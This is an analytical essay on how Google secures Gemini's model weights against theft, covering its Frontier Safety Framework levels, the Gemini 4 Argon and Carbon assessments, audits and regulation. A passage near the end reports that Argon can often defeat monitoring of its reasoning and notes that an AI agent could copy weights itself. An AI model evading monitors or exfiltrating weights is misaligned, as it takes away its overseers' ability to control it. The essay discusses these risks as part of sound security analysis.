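Delays in detection and disclosure make the lack of recent reports even less informative. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first upload. If someone began copying weights in the spring of 2025 and went unnoticed for as long, Google would discover it only in late 2026. Disclosure can add further delay. The public learned about Ding just over two months after Google found his uploads, but prosecutors announced the Iran-related charges two and a half years after Google cut off Samaneh Ghandali's access.

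Google might also decide not to disclose a theft. It published its account of Operation Aurora within about a month, but it saw no need to announce that one of its models had entered three companies' systems during Irregular's test. US rules require listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. But the government can delay a report on national security grounds, and Alphabet might judge that the loss of one model wasn't material to a company of its size.

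If nobody has stolen the weights, that may be because attackers have made few serious attempts, particularly if distillation gives them enough of what they want. A record of failed attempts would be better evidence of strong defences than the absence of a theft. Google has published such evidence for model extraction but not for attacks on the systems that store Gemini's checkpoints.

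## What level of security does Google promise for its frontier models, and who can check it?

Google makes its main public commitment about the security of Gemini's weights in its Frontier Safety Framework. The policy is organized around Critical Capability Levels, abilities that could let a model contribute to severe harm unless Google adds protection. *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the policy, recommends a level of security for models that reach each of these thresholds. Gemini seems closest to the thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The security recommended for those two should protect against dishonest employees and well-funded criminals, but not necessarily against state hackers.

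### How the promise changed between 2024 and 2026

In version 1.0, from May 2024, Google used its own security scale, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 meant standard industry controls, such as a second proof of identity at login and basic limits on access. Google compared level 1 with RAND's SL3 and specified measures for the higher levels. At level 2, most staff would no longer be able to access the raw weights on their own. At level 4, the weights would stay encrypted or protected by hardware at all times, even while the model was serving users, which would have required custom work on chips such as TPUs. But Google hadn't yet decided which level each dangerous ability required.

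In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025, Google replaced its own security scale with RAND's and dropped the concrete measures that came with the old one. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0 in September, which added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behavior. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. Google raised its recommendation for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation from SL2 to its own standard, Security Level 2+.

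Version 3.1 is also stricter in some of its wording. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which is version 3.0, gave the company's conditions for accepting the risk from a dangerous model only as examples, but in version 3.1 they read as requirements. The newer version also covers tampering with the weights, in addition to copying them.

### What version 3.1 recommends

| Critical Capability Level | Recommended security | Why Google wants this much | Why Google doesn't ask for more |
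| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Level 2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, so a leak could be highly damaging | The people who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | Level 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defences and society's response to a theft could limit the harm |
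| Can systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations (exploratory) | Level 2+ | Misuse could cause severe harm on a large scale | The harm would develop slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | Level 3 | A thief could advance more quickly to stronger models | The acceleration would come from the systems around the model as well as its weights |
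| Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful models | Google accepts substantial costs here, but says the whole field must do the same |

Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside governments. Google gives these examples:

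- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- red-team exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers, including the persistent groups often linked to states
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

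An insider risk team might have helped in Linwei Ding's case by searching his older activity records as soon as Google caught his December upload. A background check when Google hired him in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because he received the offer from Rongshu three years later.

At level 3, Google may add measures that prevent one person from getting access alone, harden the infrastructure and stop data from leaving. Level 4 may also include isolating the weights and improving data-center security. The rule against one person getting access alone appears only at level 3, which is odd because Google already applies such rules to many ordinary production services. Google may well apply them to Gemini's weights too, but it doesn't list them among its examples of security measures for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

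Level 2+ is also hard to place on RAND's scale, because Google designed it to address much the same insiders and criminals that SL3 should withstand. It seems to be a serious attempt to deal with them without all the measures SL3 would require.

### Do Google's reasons hold up?

Google argues that a small group planning a biological attack probably couldn't break into a well-defended company. That is plausible, but the group may not have to, because a more capable thief could publish or sell the weights, and anyone could then use the model. The security therefore has to withstand the most capable thief who might pass the model on.

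The argument about cyberattacks depends partly on people knowing about the theft. Society can hardly adapt to a stolen model if the state that took it keeps the theft secret, as an intelligence service probably would. The argument about automated defence is better, because a company can use AI to fix its software whether or not anyone has stolen Gemini. But many organizations are slow to install fixes, and a thief could attack them in the meantime.

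Google is probably right that a model speeds up research mostly as part of a larger system. A stolen model would be less useful without the tools and working methods Google's researchers have built around it. But those tools and methods are research secrets. The framework's security levels don't cover research secrets, and Google has made no comparable commitment to follow RAND's separate levels for them. If the secrets are easier to steal than the weights, a determined thief might get both, and Google's reason for stopping at level 3 would be much weaker.

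The stronger security could also come too late. A model reaches the level 3 threshold when Google has used it to accelerate AI progress substantially. By then, the model would have existed for some time, and a thief could have copied it before Google recommended the stronger security. Google says it may apply protections before a model reaches a threshold, and it sets earlier alert thresholds for that purpose.

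### What do the qualifications allow?

The levels are recommendations for the whole industry. Google describes each one as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and adds that its own security may often exceed them. Recommending a level doesn't commit Google to meeting it, so Google's commitment is in the conditions for accepting a model's risk.

Under those conditions, Google can go ahead with a model that has reached a threshold if the model's weights have the recommended level of security. It can also go ahead if it judges the security adequate for another reason, for example because the protection matches that of other models with similar abilities, or because it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

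If a competitor releases a model that is as good at cyberattacks as Gemini but less well protected, Google could decide that matching the competitor's security is enough. This makes some sense, since a thief who can easily get the competitor's model gains little from stealing Gemini. But AI companies publish very little about how they protect their weights, so outsiders would have trouble checking the comparison.

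Google aligns its levels with RAND's goals and principles, not with the concrete measures in RAND's report. This is reasonable, because RAND didn't intend its measures as a compliance regime, and a fixed list would go out of date as security methods change. But goals are much harder to check. An inspector could check whether a company keeps weights on laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2. To find out whether the company could withstand a skilled attacker with $10,000, the inspector would have to attack it or study its systems closely.

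The recommended levels also apply only after a model reaches a threshold, and Google might not choose the specific measures until then. Staff can enforce a new approval rule within days, but isolating the weights at level 4 could mean redesigning parts of a data center. RAND's five-year estimate for the missing SL5 defences suggests that such work can take years. If Google didn't start building level 4 security until a model could automate its researchers' work, that model might be at risk for years.

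Version 3.1 introduced the lower Tracked Capability Levels, for which Google recommends no security level. These cover models that could cause significant but not severe harm, or that could evade human oversight. For models that could evade oversight, Google only has to judge that the security is adequate.

When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that its measures against misuse have made the risk acceptable. The framework doesn't call for a similar argument that the weights are safe from theft. Google says only that its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which people try to break in to find weaknesses, and "other kinds of assessments".

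To reach its levels, Google relies on its Secure AI Framework and its "common security infrastructure". The Secure AI Framework is Google's general approach to securing AI, with six elements:

- strong security foundations
- detection and response
- automated defences
- consistent controls across platforms
- controls that adapt to new threats
- risk assessment from end to end

These aims are reasonable for almost any company, but they don't specify who may open a Gemini checkpoint. For the common infrastructure, Google links to a Google Cloud document about the security of all its services. This link supports the idea that Gemini inherits its protection from the rest of Google, but it isn't evidence of extra measures for the most dangerous models.

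### Which Gemini models have come close to a threshold?

Google tests its models for specific dangerous abilities, using what it calls early warning evaluations. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the Critical Capability Level and prepares a response, which usually includes more protection. If Google decides that the model is still far from that level and that the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold instead. That is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but outsiders can't tell whether it was without seeing the results.

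In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google assessed the model under version 3.0 of the framework and found that it reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' policies, reports the same result for the next model. The recommended security levels therefore didn't formally apply to either model. Both might have had much better protection than SL2, but the framework didn't require it.

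Gemini 4 Argon is a harder case. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's summary of its safety report, which says Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds. These are the Critical Capability Levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the Tracked Capability Level for models that might evade oversight. (An unmitigated model is one without safeguards.)

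If Argon is only "approaching" the thresholds, Google would prepare a response but wouldn't have to meet level 2+. If Google treated the model as having reached them, it would have to meet level 2+ or explain internally why less was adequate. thezvi thinks the result may have crossed the thresholds. Google says it has added protections in response, but it's unclear from its summary whether they include stronger security for the weights.

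The contents page of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the 217-page safety report, suggests that most of these protections concern how people use the model. The chapter on safety and security measures has sections on training, safeguards while the model is answering, monitoring after launch, control of AI agents, and access for trusted users. None of its headings mentions storing or protecting the weights, though the report may cover the subject under another heading.

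According to the report's headings, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved. By Google's own assessment, Argon therefore doesn't meet the threshold for level 3.

The possible threshold for evading oversight also matters for theft, because an AI agent working inside Google could copy the weights itself. Google says its security measures also protect against this. It monitors what its agents do and the reasoning they write down, and a dedicated team responds to problems. thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning, although it then does worse on hard tasks. Limiting what an agent can reach would therefore be a useful second defence, as it is against a dishonest employee.

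It is less clear how Google assessed Gemini 4 Carbon, its newest model. Google announced it on October 28 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and released it to developers, businesses and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Carbon builds on Argon's safeguards. These include special training, defences against misuse and monitoring of the model's reasoning, but the article doesn't mention protection of the weights.

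Whether Carbon needed a new assessment depends on how Google classifies it. Under the framework, two models are versions of the same one if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A new version needs a full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can tell if attackers could exploit a flaw, and Google says Carbon is better at this than its predecessors. Its score and Google's claim seem like good reasons to test Carbon again for the cyberattack threshold. It isn't clear whether Google has published a separate safety report with the results.

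Google has released a model before its safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late March of that year without one. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The Argon report is far longer and came out in the same month as the model's general release. Google has become more open about what its models can do, but outsiders learn much less from the report about who could steal them.

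### Who tests Google's security now?

Google does most of the checking of its security itself. Its penetration testers may be employees or outside contractors, and the framework doesn't include their results. At least once a year, Google also reviews the framework and whether the company has followed it. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then look at that assessment. Google doesn't name these bodies in the framework or promise to publish their findings.

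Outsiders do test the models. The Argon report has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Help Net Security reports that outside red teams tested Argon's safeguards, and that Google is taking part in a voluntary US government program for access to models before their release. But these tests examine what Gemini will do for a user, so they don't show how many employees can copy its weights.

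It can also be hard to judge the testers. In a comment under thezvi's post on Google's Gemini 3 report, a reader objects that Google didn't name its outside testers. If Google had named them, the testers could at least have confirmed its basic account of their findings.

Google Cloud's certifications involve more direct checks of security. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines whether a company's controls exist and, in the more demanding version, whether they worked over several months. An ISO 27001 auditor checks how a company manages information security. Both audits provide useful evidence about the systems that Gemini shares with cloud customers. But each covers only the services and locations in its stated scope, and customers mainly want assurance about their own data. A certificate for a cloud service that offers Gemini wouldn't necessarily cover the research systems that hold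 unreleased checkpoints. Neither audit tests whether a company meets any of RAND's security levels.

Independent ratings mostly use what companies publish. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a nonprofit's comparison of seven AI developers, describes Google DeepMind's report on chemical and biological tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and Anthropic's report on Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed. The comparison is useful for judging how thoroughly companies test their models, but it doesn't measure how well they guard them. A security rating based on public documents wouldn't reliably measure that either, because a company with poor defences could outscore a better-defended one by publishing a longer policy.

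### What can governments require?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Google agreed in 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state attackers. Google names the same two groups in its description of level 2+. The code may be one reason Google introduced that level, though Google doesn't say so.

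The code also requires companies to give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. This is a much clearer duty than the one in Google's own framework, under which Google only "aims" to share information with governments if a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

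Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the law's requirements for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission sent information requests the same month. It could use such a request to learn how a company stores its weights and who can read them, but the public might never see the answers. Even so, officials who can demand internal documents are much better placed to check a company's security than people who can only read its published framework.

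California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. They also can't make materially false statements about whether they are following the framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

This gives Google a legal reason to keep its published promises, but the promises are flexible. Google might still be following its framework if it gave a model less than level 2+ security and could show that it had judged the protection adequate. California also doesn't require an outside audit. It counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so a company might not have to report that a foreign state had stolen its weights.

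Audits under an Illinois law are due to begin in 2028. They could answer questions that no outsider can answer now if the auditors can read access records, interview engineers and test the controls on a real checkpoint. Auditors who only compare Google's written procedures with its framework will mostly learn whether the two are consistent.

Google made a newer promise in September 2026, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed a White House accord with other AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls and their ability to detect problems. The accord also provides for an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary.

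### Should Google promise more?

Google defends its present levels by arguing that stricter controls slow down researchers, so their strictness should be in proportion to the danger. This is a fair argument for a model that can do little harm. It is harder to assess for Argon, because Google doesn't publish how much moving from level 2+ to level 3 would slow research or reduce the chance of theft. If Google already requires two people's approval for most access to the weights, promising to do so could add little delay.

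Google also argues that its precautions will be effective only if other developers adopt them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance a year of losing its weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model gets out in a year is about 41%. If Google alone reduces its risk to 1%, that chance falls only to about 35%. If all five companies reduce their risk to 1%, it falls to about 5%.

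But the example assumes that the five models are equally capable. If Gemini can do something dangerous that its competitors can't, Google's improvement would reduce the risk of thieves getting that ability from 10% to 1%, whatever the others did. The argument for waiting is therefore weakest when Google is ahead. Every company might also point to the others' security as a reason not to improve its own.

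*Closing the AI Security Gap* makes the opposing case for the whole industry, arguing that even SL3, its rough estimate of frontier companies' current security, is too weak because it isn't designed to stop attackers with more resources than crime syndicates. It also argues that the latest models may rival some of the best-resourced hackers, and that a similar jump in biological abilities could come within six to twelve months. If the estimate is right for Google, the company already exceeds its own recommendation for models at the weapons and cyber thresholds, and could raise its promise to level 3 without doing much more.

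thezvi is less worried about Google's decisions so far, and considers those of the three leading laboratories reasonable. His objection is that the companies judge their models as a whole after running many tests, and none of them will commit to much in advance. This works if the people in charge take the purpose of the rules seriously. It fails if they are under pressure to release a model and looking for a reason to call it safe.

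Google could answer part of this criticism without revealing details that would help attackers. It could state which security level applies to each new model, whether the model met that level or used one of the exceptions, and which outside organization checked. It could also let auditors confirm that no single person can copy the weights without someone else's involvement. The NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute shows that Google can give consultants detailed access to a sensitive system and publish their findings. A similar review of the systems that store Gemini's checkpoints would be much better evidence of their security than another version of the framework.
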